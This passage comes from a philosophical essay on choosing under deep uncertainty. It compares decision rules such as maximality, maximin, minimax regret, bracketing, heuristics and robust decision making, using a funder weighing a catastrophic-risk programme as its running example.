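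Thornley concludes that it is wrong to choose an option that is not best on any assignment, and permissible to choose one that is uniquely best on some assignment. You can find a permissible option by asking what probability you would give if forced to name one, then using it to maximise expected value. Someone who would say 60% for the programme may run it, and someone who would say 30% may do nothing. Thornley wrote that this takes clueless people almost back to where they began. A commenter replied that clueless people could still use one probability for one decision and another for the next, and Thornley agreed that "almost" might be an overstatement.

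### Clifton's objections and a test that failed

Clifton, one of the judges, raised three objections. The first is that being best on one assignment of probabilities is very weak support for an option. Working for a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one assignment and terrible on another that favours campaigning for a pause. If a third option is excellent by common-sense morality but best on no assignment, Clifton thinks it should still be permissible. Thornley replied that it could be, once other moral views are taken into account, because the rule covers only what impartial concern for consequences permits.

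Second, Clifton doubted that anyone can tell which options are best on some assignment, given how many options we have. Thornley's essay had proposed a test that compares an option with its "flanking variants". For a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, these could be donations of $4.99 and $5.01. Reflecting on your present evidence could hardly convince you that $5 is better than both, so Thornley inferred that $5 is not best on any assignment.

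In the comments, a reader pointed out that an option can fail to beat both neighbours without losing to either, because all three might be tied. Thornley conceded that the test therefore doesn't rule out actions. The lives example shows why. If the certain option saved 50 lives instead, it would never be uniquely best, but it would tie with both bets when X has a probability of 50%, and no mixture of the bets would improve on it at one probability without doing worse at another. Ruling out the $5 donation would require showing that reflection could never lead you to consider it even joint best. Thornley still thinks it never could, but admits that this test is much harder to apply.

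The third objection is to preferring the coin. Clifton thinks you should never have to prefer a mixture of two options to a third if you don't prefer either of the two to the third. You are supposed to prefer the coin to saving one life before the toss, but you know that once it lands, you will hold one of the two bets and won't prefer that bet to saving one life. Thornley answered that anyone who rejects the preference for the coin must give up one of the principles behind the argument. Fairness may also provide a counterexample to Clifton's principle. If you can help either Amy or Bobby, you may prefer tossing a coin to simply helping Bobby, without preferring to help Amy.

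Thornley also pointed out a stranger consequence. Suppose a lottery gives a 96% chance of saving nobody and a 2% chance of each bet. It saves two lives in expectation whatever the probability of X, so you should prefer it to saving one life for certain, although it will almost surely save nobody. Anyone who maximises expected value must accept gambles like that, but this one is peculiar because neither bet on its own would justify giving up the certain life.

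The argument is strong against middling options, but it gives the funder little guidance. If the only options are running the programme and doing nothing, each is uniquely best for some probabilities in the range, so Thornley's rule permits both, just as maximality does.

### Judging by the worst case

*Maximin over the set* scores each option by its lowest expected value on any assignment in the set, and picks the option with the highest score. The programme's lowest expected value is −0.4 and doing nothing is worth 0, so under this rule the funder should do nothing.

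The maximin rule accounts for a common preference for known odds. With the earlier urn of 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion, many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of odds can justify both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires blue to be more likely than red. Maximin justifies both because it compares bets by their lowest possible chance of winning, which is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

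In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences fit this rule. One of their assumptions, *uncertainty aversion*, is that if you are indifferent between two gambles, you consider a mixture of them at least as good as either. Another weakens the usual independence axiom, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third prospect preserves your preference between them. They require this only when the third prospect is worth the same in every state of the world. With some standard assumptions, these imply that you choose as if by maximin over some set of probabilities.

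The best-known objection is that the rule considers only the worst case. Puppe and Schlag (2006) discuss this objection for the older form of maximin, which compares worst outcomes without using probabilities and so focuses on the worst state "regardless of how low" its payoffs are. In the running example, if the programme's chance of success were between 33% and 70%, its lowest expected gain would be −0.01 and maximin would reject it. If the range were 34% to 70%, the lowest expected gain would be +0.02 and maximin would accept it. Maximin ignores the highest expected gain, which is 1.1 points in both cases.

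Maximin can also pick an option that is worse than a lottery between other options. One of Troffaes's examples involves six gambles on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Maximin picks the gamble that pays 2.35 whatever happens. Another gamble pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. A lottery that gives a 20% chance of the 4-or-nothing gamble and an 80% chance of the 3-or-2 gamble pays 2.4 on average whichever way the coin lands. Maximin would pick this lottery if it were offered, so the fault depends on which options are available.

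A more serious problem for decisions about risk is that maximin's verdict can depend on what the numbers measure. Suppose that the baseline risk, so far fixed at 10%, is uncertain too, and that the assignments that are most optimistic about the programme are the most pessimistic about the baseline:

| | 20% chance of success | 70% chance of success | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if nobody acts | 8% | 12% | 12% |
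| Risk with the programme | 8.4% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

The programme is still expected either to raise the risk by 0.4 points or to lower it by 1.1. But the worst-case total risk is now 12% without the programme and 10.9% with it, so someone who applies maximin to total risk should run the programme, while someone who applies it to the change in risk should still do nothing. Advocates of maximin usually intend it for total outcomes, which would mean that "do nothing" was correct in the original example only because everyone agreed about the baseline.

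### Regret and the middle of the range

Under *minimax regret*, the funder chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's expected value and that of the best option on the same probability assignment. The largest expected regret from running the programme is 0.4 points, which occurs if its chance of success is 20%. The largest from doing nothing is 1.1 points, which occurs if the chance is 70%, so the funder would run the programme. If the funder may use a lottery, running the programme with a probability of about 73% minimises the largest expected regret, at about 0.3 points.

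The attraction of this rule is that it takes both ends of the range into account. Its best-known fault is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose a rival programme lowers the risk by 2 points if the first approach is wrong and raises it by 3 points if the first approach is right:

| | 20% chance of success | 70% chance of success | Largest expected regret |
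|---|---|---|---|
| Run the first programme | −0.4 | +1.1 | 1.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Run the rival programme | +1.0 | −1.5 | 2.6 |

Adding the rival changes the minimax regret choice from running the first programme to doing nothing. One can defend the change, since the funder now has more to lose by backing the wrong approach. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats such reversals as a way to detect from people's choices that they perceive the odds as ambiguous. But the new choice is hard to defend here, because doing nothing is no longer best at any probability. The rival beats it below 40%, and the first programme beats it above 1/3. By Thornley's argument, some lottery must therefore beat it too. For example, a lottery that gives the first programme a 65% chance and the rival a 35% chance has an expected gain of between 0.09 and 0.19 points.

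*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives each probability assignment a weight and multiplies the regret by it, so that less plausible assignments count for less. Suppose the set contains only two assignments, 20% with a weight of 1 and 70% with a weight of 0.3. The regret from doing nothing falls from 1.1 to 0.33, which is less than the 0.4 from running the programme, so the funder should do nothing. However, someone has to choose the weights, and a person who could justify them exactly might have been able to use a single probability instead of a set.

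The *midpoint* rule compares the middle of each option's range of expected values. It is a special case of a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) discusses. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst cases, and a more optimistic chooser gives the best case more weight. In the running example, the programme beats doing nothing if the best case gets a weight of more than about 27%. The midpoint rule gives each case a weight of 50%, so the programme is worth 0.35 points.

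Defenders of the midpoint can answer the earlier charge of false precision by saying that they use 45% because any other point would lean towards optimism or pessimism without a reason, and that they don't claim it is the right probability. The midpoint also minimises the largest possible error in the estimate. But it depends only on the two ends of the range, which are often the hardest part to justify. If the lowest reasonable chance of success were 0% instead of 20%, the expected value at the midpoint would fall from 0.35 to 0.05.

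The midpoint rule and minimax regret (without lotteries) always agree when there are only two options and one has a fixed value, as doing nothing does here. Both favour running the programme exactly when its largest possible gain exceeds its largest possible loss. Their agreement in the first table is therefore not independent support for running it.

### Preferring an option to a degree

In another of the winning essays, Vinding objected that under maximality, a single probability assignment can make an option permissible even if every other assignment counts against it. If a group of people will be tortured for life unless you act, and the expected effect of acting ranges from preventing all the torture to adding a nanosecond of it, maximality permits you to do nothing. But if trivial evidence then ruled out the added nanosecond, you would be obliged to act. Vinding finds it implausible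 that such weak evidence should matter so much when all the evidence before it made no difference. The boundaries of the set of assignments are usually vague, so the verdict might also depend on an arbitrary decision about where to draw them.

Vinding suggests that one option can be better than another to a degree. In one version, which Vinding offers as an illustration rather than a finished theory, an option that beats another on every assignment is fully better. Otherwise, the degree is

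(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A's range + half-width of B's range)

The programme's range is 1.5 points wide, so its half-width is 0.75. Doing nothing has a half-width of 0, so the programme is better to degree 0.35 / 0.75 = 0.47, on a scale from −1 (fully worse) to 1 (fully better). When the other option is worth 0, the degree is also the share of the range above zero minus the share below it, here 73% − 27%. If the programme's chance of success ran from 33% to 70%, the degree would be 0.98. Raising the lower bound to 34%, the small change that reversed maximin's verdict, would only increase the degree to 1.

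The method also gives some weight to an act's clear benefit when its remote effects are very uncertain. If an act is certain to produce 10 units of benefit and its remote effects have an expected value anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000, it is better than doing nothing to degree 10 / 1,000 = 0.01. Greater uncertainty about remote effects weakens the case for the act but never removes it. Vinding suggests using the degree to decide how much to stake on an option and how much effort to put into learning more.

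One judge was unsure how to understand degrees, since under maximality we either prefer one option to another or we don't. That objection seems answerable, because a funder could use a degree of 0.47 to decide how much money to commit. But DiGiovanni doubted that we could work out the degree when total consequences are at stake. If the ends of the range are too vague, we can't tell which is further from zero, so even the sign of the degree is unclear. Vinding agreed that this can happen but expected it to leave far fewer choices unresolved than maximality does. Degrees close to zero, such as 0.01, would be among the first to become unclear.

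Another objection from the judges is that adding the same background prospect to both options can reverse the ranking. Vinding's example has four assignments at the corners of the set, and a background prospect Z worth −1, −1, +1 and +1 on them:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A with Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
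| B with Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A is better without Z and B is better with it, although Z has nothing to do with the choice. Maximin had the same problem when the baseline risk was uncertain. Vinding replied that such a reversal may be reasonable if what matters is the range of total outcomes, and that it can occur only where maximality gives no ranking anyway. But in policy, such a reversal would mean that two governments with the same evidence about a policy's effects might have to make opposite choices because of unrelated uncertainties, such as the risk of an asteroid impact.

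One judge would prefer to develop a rule that takes the midpoint of the *difference* between two options, which removes anything they share. That rule can produce a cycle. Suppose that on three probability assignments A is worth 1, 1 and −2, B is worth −1, 2 and −1, and C is always worth 0. The difference between A and B runs from −1 to +2, so its midpoint is +0.5 and A ranks above B. The differences between B and C and between C and A have the same range, so B ranks above C and C ranks above A. The rule therefore doesn't identify a best option.

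### Money pumps

Another way to test a rule is to see what happens to someone who follows it through a series of choices. The standard case for expected value relies on four axioms. *On The Independence Axiom* summarises the usual argument for them, which is that anyone who violates one can be turned into a *money pump*, someone who can be led through a series of trades that leaves them worse off. One axiom, completeness, requires a person either to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. People who use maximality give up completeness.

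Suppose a funder has arranged an inspection that is certain to lower the risk by 0.1 points. Someone offers to replace it with the programme. Compared with the inspection, the programme's expected gain is between −0.5 and +1.0 points, so maximality permits the exchange. Then someone offers to cancel the programme and do nothing. Compared with doing nothing, the programme's expected gain is between −0.4 and +1.1 points, so maximality permits this too. After two permissible steps, the funder has given up a certain 0.1-point reduction in risk and received nothing in return.

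Johan Gustafsson defends a money-pump argument of this kind for completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). One reply is that maximality never requires the funder to make either exchange, whereas a person with circular preferences would feel obliged to make every trade. The argument therefore also needs the claim that rational preferences shouldn't even permit such a loss.

Another reply, which Thornley has defended elsewhere, is to adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. A funder who gave up the inspection would then refuse to cancel the programme, because doing nothing is worse than the inspection. However, this makes the choice depend on the past. A funder who never had the option of the inspection could cancel the same programme, even though both funders face the same options with the same consequences. Gustafsson's argument relies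 on the natural assumption that only what lies ahead should matter, but keeping to a plan often means letting past decisions count. The policy also requires remembering which options were turned down, which is a practical difficulty for a government whose staff and ministers keep changing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses similar replies to Elga's pair of bets about the weather, where someone with a set of probabilities could refuse both bets and so turn down a guaranteed $5. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that a rule may legitimately permit both refusals, and that if Elga's argument worked, it would also show that any two goods can be ranked, which would be a surprising conclusion to draw from a puzzle about betting. Trouble with a series of choices may be a reason to reject a decision rule without being a reason to claim more precise beliefs than the evidence supports.

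Maximin's problem with sequences is worse, because it can require a loss. The coin toss between the two bets about X has an expected value of 50 lives whatever the probability of X, so someone using maximin would choose it over saving one life for certain. Once the coin has landed, they hold a single bet whose lowest expected value is less than one life. If they can still exchange it for the certain life, maximin requires them to. They start with a plan worth 50 lives and end up saving one, however the coin lands. Schervish and colleagues link this kind of incoherence to maximin's violation of the independence axiom. Someone could avoid it by committing to the whole plan in advance, if they can trust themselves to keep to it. Maximality would permit the exchange without requiring it.

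### The precautionary principle

In public policy, this debate has mostly been about the *precautionary principle*. Under the modest version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown it is safe. Philosophers have often interpreted the principle as a form of maximin. Stephen Gardiner, for example, defends maximin only under conditions taken from John Rawls: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and the alternatives could have unacceptable results.

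The running example doesn't clearly meet these conditions. Doing nothing guarantees only that the funder won't make things worse, and it leaves a 10% risk of catastrophe, which is presumably unacceptable. The funder also has good reason to care about reducing that risk by another percentage point or two.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle forbids everything. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but lets others die while they wait for a good one. If any serious possible harm is enough to forbid a policy, the principle forbids both strict and lax testing. It appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. In the running example, the principle forbids the programme because the programme might raise the risk, and forbids doing nothing because the programme might have lowered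 it.

This objection does not apply to maximin, which compares the worst cases and always permits at least one option. Sunstein accepts something close to maximin for catastrophes to which nobody can assign probabilities. But when the remedy might increase the risk it targets, catastrophe is possible with or without it. Maximin's recommendation then depends on which worst case is slightly worse, or on whether the funder measures the total risk or the change in it.

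Daniel Steel replies to Sunstein in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Steel treats the precautionary principle as a template, and anyone who applies it must specify how serious a harm has to be, how much evidence of it is required, and what precaution to take. The precaution must also be *consistent*, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends it must not also forbid it. If a version forbids every option, a different version is needed. Among consistent precautions, Steel prefers those with the fewest harmful side effects.

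Suppose the funder's version covers any plausible threat of adding 1 point or more to the risk of catastrophe. It is inconsistent, because it recommends action against the existing 10% risk but forbids the programme, which might add 1 point. A version that covers only threats of 5 points or more would recommend the programme without forbidding it. This answers the charge of paralysis, although a funder who already wanted to run the programme could choose a threshold that permits it. The higher threshold also works only because the possible backfire is much smaller than the existing danger. If the programme might add 10 points, and the evidence for that was as good as the evidence for the existing danger, any version that recommended action against the danger would also forbid the programme, and the funder would have to look for a different precaution.

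## Choosing without a verdict on total consequences

Maximality lets people who can't compare total consequences do almost anything, and most of the stricter rules depend on the endpoints of a range, which nobody can locate. An altruist might therefore stop trying to judge the total and choose on other grounds. Philosophers have suggested counting only the consequences one can judge, following simple rules of thumb, and relying on duties that hold regardless of the total.

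### Setting aside what one cannot judge

Most donors who compare malaria nets with granting wishes see that nets save children's lives and don't go on to consider population growth. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this habit into a theory of *bracketing*, which holds that a choice should rest on the effects one can judge.

In their example, nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and a wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future generations get −100 if natural resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, and could be anything from 30% to 80% if the donor pays for nets.

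| Beneficiary | Nets | Wish |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Sick child | 0 | 1 |
| Future generations | −70 to +5 | 5 |
| Total | −60 to +15 | 6 |

Nets have the higher total if the chance of running out is below 36% and the lower total if it is above, so maximality permits either gift. Once the donor sets future generations aside, nets are better by 10 to 1.

The numbers need a small correction, though. Future generations do no better with nets anywhere in the range, and they do worse almost everywhere. By the paper's own definition that is a clear verdict for the wish, so the donor cannot set future generations aside. If the range started at 20%, nets could leave future generations with as much as 20, the comparison would be open, and bracketing would favour nets as intended. Any starting point below 30% would work, so a donor should buy nets if the lower end is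 29% but gets no answer if it is 30%. Vinding's complaint about maximality therefore applies here too, since too much depends on the exact edge of the set of probabilities.

The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to the basic idea on the grounds that when the evidence about future generations is mixed, the reasons on their behalf do not balance exactly, so a reason concerning somebody else need not settle the choice. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes a particular way of weighing reasons. On their view, if it is unclear which option serves a beneficiary's interests, that beneficiary gives no reason for either. They support this view mainly by its results in cases like the donor's, so their argument will not persuade anyone who finds those results unjustified.

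### One beneficiary at a time, or in groups

In *bottom-up* bracketing, one compares the options for each beneficiary separately, drops those for whom the comparison is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. In *top-down* bracketing, one finds the largest groups whose combined welfare can be compared across the options, meaning groups to which nobody could be added without making the comparison unclear. One option ranks above another if it is better for at least one of these groups and the other is better for none.

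Both versions choose nets in the repaired example, but they can disagree. Suppose some event might or might not happen, and its probability could be anything from 0 to 1:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, event doesn't happen | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, event doesn't happen | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

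Ben does better with A if the event is more than 2/3 likely, and Cara does better with A if it is less than 1/3 likely. Neither comparison is clear, so bottom-up bracketing leaves out Ben and Cara and selects A because it is better for Ann. But whatever happens, the total for all three people is 20 units with B and 11 with A. Top-down bracketing selects B because this total is clearly higher, and Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason.

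Top-down bracketing, the version Kollin and colleagues prefer, also has an odd result. If we add a fourth person, Dan, who gets the same as Ann, it favours A for Ann and Ben as a pair and A for Cara and Dan as a pair, but B for all four together. Kollin and colleagues think this is correct, because Ben and Cara provide a strong reason for B only when considered together.

### Going round in circles

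The most serious objection to both versions is that they can rank options in a cycle. Here the event's probability is again unknown:

| | Ann | Ben, if the event happens | Ben, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether X or Y is better for Ben, so Ann's interests decide, and they favor X. It is also unclear whether Y or Z is better for Ben, so Ann's interests decide again, and they favor Y. But Z is certainly better for Ben than X, by 8 or 10 units, which outweighs Ann's loss of 2. So X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X.

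Someone who has to choose once among the three can treat them all as permissible. Kollin and colleagues adopt a rule that excludes an option only if another option beats it and also beats everything the first option beats. This rule excludes none of the options in the cycle.

Bracketing can also lead you to accept a needless loss when you face a series of offers. Suppose you hold X, and someone offers you a slightly worse version of it in exchange. If you refuse, you may swap X for Y, and if you refuse that too, you may swap X for Z. Reasoning backwards, you would take Z at the last step, so your choice at the second step is between Y and Z, and you would take Y. Your choice at the first step is then between the worse X and Y, and under bracketing you would take the worse X. But you could have kept the original X by refusing every offer.

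The reply is to use ordinary totals to rule out plans before bracketing begins. Z has a higher total than X whichever probabilities are used, which rules out both keeping X to the end and accepting the worse X. That leaves taking Y or holding out for Z, and bracketing picks Y. This avoids the loss, but you must now prefer Y to the worse X at the first step, even though bracketing alone ranks the worse X above Y. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they think a clear verdict on totals should always take precedence. They are less sure how their rule handles research. Research might make further beneficiaries' interests clear, but the rule may not recommend it even when it obviously should.

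### Persons or moments

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), which shared second place in the cluelessness competition, defends the version that Kollin and colleagues rejected. In the case of Ann, Ben and Cara, Ann could complain if we chose B, but given what anyone knows, Ben and Cara could not complain about either choice. If reasons to help come from individual people, we should ask which option each person's prospects favour before we add anything up.

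The essay supports this with a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. An infinite line of people has one person at every whole-number level of welfare, negative and positive. Each person then becomes 100 units better off. There is still exactly one person at every level, so the list of levels alone shows no change, even though everyone has gained. Clifton, who co-wrote the paper that rejected bottom-up bracketing, found the essay's case compelling.

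Kagan's example shows that it matters who gets what, but not that we should ignore what Ben and Cara gain as a pair. If they could agree to share whatever they received, each would get 10 from B and 5 from A, so both would ask for B.

A bigger difficulty is that most future people will exist only if we act in a particular way. Clifton gives the example of Alice, who will have a happy life if we choose A and will never exist if we choose B. If non-existence counts as zero, Alice counts in favour of A. But vast numbers of people like her count in favour of each option, so adding them up makes the verdict unclear again. Top-down bracketing has a similar problem, because one of its groups can contain the happy people who would exist only under A, while another contains those who would exist only under B.

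Impartial Partially rejects the idea that someone who never exists has a welfare level of zero, but accepts that a life of terrible suffering would be a reason against creating it. If A would save somebody from malaria but might also cause such a life to exist, with a probability nobody can determine, either choice is permissible. Bottom-up bracketing therefore gives less guidance than the donation example suggests, and Impartial Partially holds that this is correct in such cases.

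A commenter, tobycrisford, described an act that gives you a snack now, leaves broken glass that will probably injure somebody in a hundred years, and affects the far future in ways you can't judge. The far-future effects could also help or harm the injured person, so bracketing may leave that person out of the decision and favor the act. Impartial Partially replied that if we can predict the injury, we can probably judge its effect on the victim's life, and that a duty not to injure people forbids the act anyway. Jim Buhler noted that you also may not know whether the snack improves your own life as a whole, in which case bracketing would favor neither choice.

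One remedy is to count moments of a life instead of whole lives. The pain of the cut is then bad whatever else happens to the victim, and it outweighs the pleasure of the snack. Kollin and colleagues had already suggested using short "person-episodes". But as DiGiovanni pointed out in the discussion, a moment in a far-future life is no more certain to exist than the person who would live it, so there are again groups on opposite sides.

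Counting regions of space and time avoids this. A given region might contain one happy person if we choose A and a different one if we choose B. Nobody can tell which choice is better for that region, so we leave it out of the comparison. Clifton thinks regions are the unit most likely to yield practical advice, but admits that they don't seem to matter morally. People matter, and perhaps their experiences do too, but a region matters only because of who is in it.

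### What bracketing implies for work on a grave risk

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near future, because the effects on later generations are usually unclear. This does not necessarily rule out work on catastrophes, which would also kill people alive today.

In the running example, suppose the catastrophe would kall all 8 billion people now living and the programme's chance of success is between 40% and 70%. The programme then lowers the risk by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, preventing 16 million to 88 million expected deaths among people now living. If the units of value allow the donor to set later generations aside, bracketing favours the programme over doing nothing. The programme might also be better than other ways of saving lives. Saving 16 million lives with nets would cost $72 billion at $4,500 each, and there may not be enough people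 left to protect at that price.

If the chance of success could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, the programme could cause up to 32 million expected deaths among the living or prevent up to 88 million. It is then unclear whether the programme is good for them, so bracketing sets aside their interests along with everyone else's. Bracketing can stop doubts about the far future from overriding a known benefit or harm, but it can't establish whether an intervention helps or harms people. Kollin and colleagues suspect that much work on catastrophic risk has this problem, since even drawing attention to a danger may give ideas to people who want to cause it.

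Even where bracketing favours an option, DiGiovanni doubts the verdict should carry as much weight as one that covered all the effects. *Impartial Partially* answers that we treat ordinary gambles the same way. If saving a life has an even chance of later causing an enormous benefit or an equally large harm, we save the life without hesitation, although we know the later effect will not be zero.

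### Rules of thumb

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) address two worries about everyday decisions. Someone who is clueless about long-run effects may be unable to choose, and someone who tries to work them out may have to deliberate endlessly over trivial matters. Thorstad and Mogensen respond by distinguishing *substantive* rationality, which concerns the act a person chooses, from *procedural* rationality, which concerns how the person chooses it. A simple rule, or *heuristic*, can be a rational way to choose even if it leaves out most of what is at stake.

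Ignoring information can improve a decision when the information is unreliable enough. Suppose nets have a known advantage of 10 units over another charity, and the long-run difference is typically about 10 units in either direction. A donor who always goes by the known advantage picks the better charity 84% of the time. A donor who also adds an estimate of the long-run difference that is typically wrong by 100 units, and takes the result at face value, picks the better charity only about 55% of the time.

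The example works because the long-run difference is small. If that difference is typically 1,000 units, the simple rule succeeds 50.4% of the time, as in the random walk with a million remote effects. If long-run effects tend to oppose the known advantage, the rule does worse than a coin toss.

*Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* presses this objection. Karnofsky has argued that obeying common-sense morality often has unexpectedly good outcomes and that violating it often has unexpectedly bad ones. The post replies that such experience is local, and asks why a rule's success should carry over to effects on the whole future. Thorstad and Mogensen have a good answer to the worry about endless deliberation, because a month spent on the remote effects of lunch would be wasted. They are less persuasive about grave risks, where the stakes justify a month of thought. A rule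 for those decisions needs its own track record, which is hard to get because nobody can count the total consequences of following common sense the way a hospital can count deaths before and after it adopts a checklist.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Lenman's response to cluelessness was to set aside the pursuit of good long-run results and try to live virtuously, with dignity and mutual respect. Many moral theories allow this because they include duties that don't depend on adding up consequences. One of the most widely accepted concerns the difference between doing harm and allowing it. In a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, you are driving to save five people from the tide, and someone who can't get out of the way is blocking the only road. Most people think you must let the five drown rather than run over the one.

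In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that remote effects are an even bigger problem for such duties than for consequentialism. They imagine a sealed box containing a pair of magic dice. Shaking the box earns you $1 and rolls the dice. A low roll will save somebody's life, and a high roll will kill somebody. If doing harm is worse than failing to help, you should leave the box alone.

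Driving to the supermarket, like helping the old woman across the road, changes who is born, and so who later drives. MacAskill and Mogensen cite figures suggesting that an American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and that three accidents in 1,000 are fatal. That is about one fatal accident for every hundred drivers who would not otherwise have existed. The drive will also prevent accidents that other drivers would have had, because those drivers will now never exist.

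Suppose a drive eventually causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000, and that causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one. The drive then scores 1,000 − 2 × 1,000 = −1,000. If you stay at home, people will still die and others will still be saved, but you will only have allowed it, so the deaths and the lives saved count equally and the score is zero. Even rescuing a child on the way would raise the drive's score only to −999. It seems to follow that you should do as little as possible for the rest of your life. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd, and therefore a reason to doubt the principles that led to it.

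### Ways out of paralysis

Lenman would say that effects nobody could foresee don't count. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no sensible line between foreseeable and unforeseeable effects could matter that much. If an effect had to be certain before it counted, people would be free to endanger others recklessly. We also can't ignore every outcome below some fixed probability. Suppose pressing a button carried a risk of killing one person, and the risk was just small enough to ignore. You should still think again if you learned that the same risk was of killing a million.

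Perhaps the later drivers are responsible for their own accidents. But an arms dealer who sells to a murderous dictator shares the blame for what the dictator does, even if another dealer would have made the sale. The arms dealer knows what the weapons are for, though, while someone buying milk has no comparable knowledge of what anyone else will do, and this difference weakens the reply.

It may matter more that the drive makes nobody's prospects worse. As far as anyone can tell, each person is as likely to gain from it as to lose, so nobody has grounds to object in advance. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with the example of an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save more patients on board. They think buying the ambulance would be wrong even though it might improve everyone's chances of survival.

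Vaccination suggests the opposite. Officials know that a flu vaccine may give a few people a nerve disease, and most of us accept this if the vaccine improves everyone's prospects. Unlike pedestrians, vaccinated people have usually agreed to the risk, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. But someone who thinks the ambulance is wrong because its makers designed it to kill can still allow the drive to the supermarket.

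Staying still can also do harm rather than merely allow it. If an earthquake throws you on top of somebody who can't breathe under your weight, and you stay there, you have killed that person. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual. They also think that even if the argument doesn't require stillness, it probably requires something almost as unattractive, such as a life without plans.

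Their own reply is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future. The argument assumed that remote benefits and harms were equally likely, which need not be true of actions aimed at the far future. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* notes that people who believe in duties against harm can still permit killing one person to save billions, because the benefit is so much larger than the harm. If causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, an action that prevents more than twice as many deaths as it causes is worth doing. But someone without a verdict on total consequences can't use this reply, because they can't tell which actions meet that condition. They need one of the other replies, and the appeal to everyone's prospects seems the most promising.

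### Duties and a single risk

The distinction between doing and allowing harm also changes the arithmetic for a single risk. A funder whose programme backfires has done harm, while a funder who stays out has only allowed the existing risk to continue. If harm done counts k times as much as harm prevented, the break-even probability of success becomes

p = k·h / (k·h + b)

With a benefit of 2 points and a harm of 1, the break-even chance of success rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when harm done gets twice the usual weight (k = 2), and to 60% when it gets three times the usual weight (k = 3). Since the original chance of success was 60%, someone who used the triple weight would be indifferent between running the programme and not running it.

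People who give some weight to several moral views can combine duties with bracketing. Suppose someone takes both total consequences and ordinary duties seriously and is considering a pointless act of cruelty. Its total consequences might be worth anything from −1,000 to +1,000, and as a breach of duty it scores −5. Averaging the two scores gives no clear answer. DiGiovanni has proposed setting aside views that can't rank the options, since they don't count against either choice, and choosing by the remaining views. Here that leaves ordinary duties, which rule out the cruelty.

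It gives less help with the funder's programme. A duty of honesty forbids exaggerating the programme's chance of success, whatever the long-term consequences, but a funder who has honestly put that chance at 20% to 70% still has to decide whether to pay for the programme.

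## Testing plans against many possible futures

A funder who cannot narrow the range of 20% to 70% can still change the programme. A version that starts small and stops if early results are poor might give up some of the benefit but avoid most of the harm. *Robust decision making* is a method for finding such plans by testing each one in many possible futures and looking for one that does acceptably in most of them.

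Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed the method around 2000 for *deep uncertainty*, where people can describe what might happen but don't know, or can't agree on, how likely it is. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, instead of asking what the distant future will bring. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) warned that uncertainty often leads people to do nothing or to take steps that make the long-term outlook worse.

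### How the method works

RAND describes the method as a cycle of steps, which come down to these:

1. List the uncertainties, the possible plans, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them, usually in the form of a computer model.
2. Run each plan through many combinations of the uncertain factors. Each combination is one future.
3. Search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails. This step is called *scenario discovery*.
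4. Compare the plans' strengths and weaknesses, revise them or add new ones, and repeat.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) uses as its main example an early study by Robalino and Lempert on whether governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax. The model simulated many buyers of energy whose decisions affected the economy and one another. Some inputs were well known, but for others, such as the effect of energy costs on economic growth, Robalino and Lempert had only a plausible range. They could not run every combination of inputs because there were far too many, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest.

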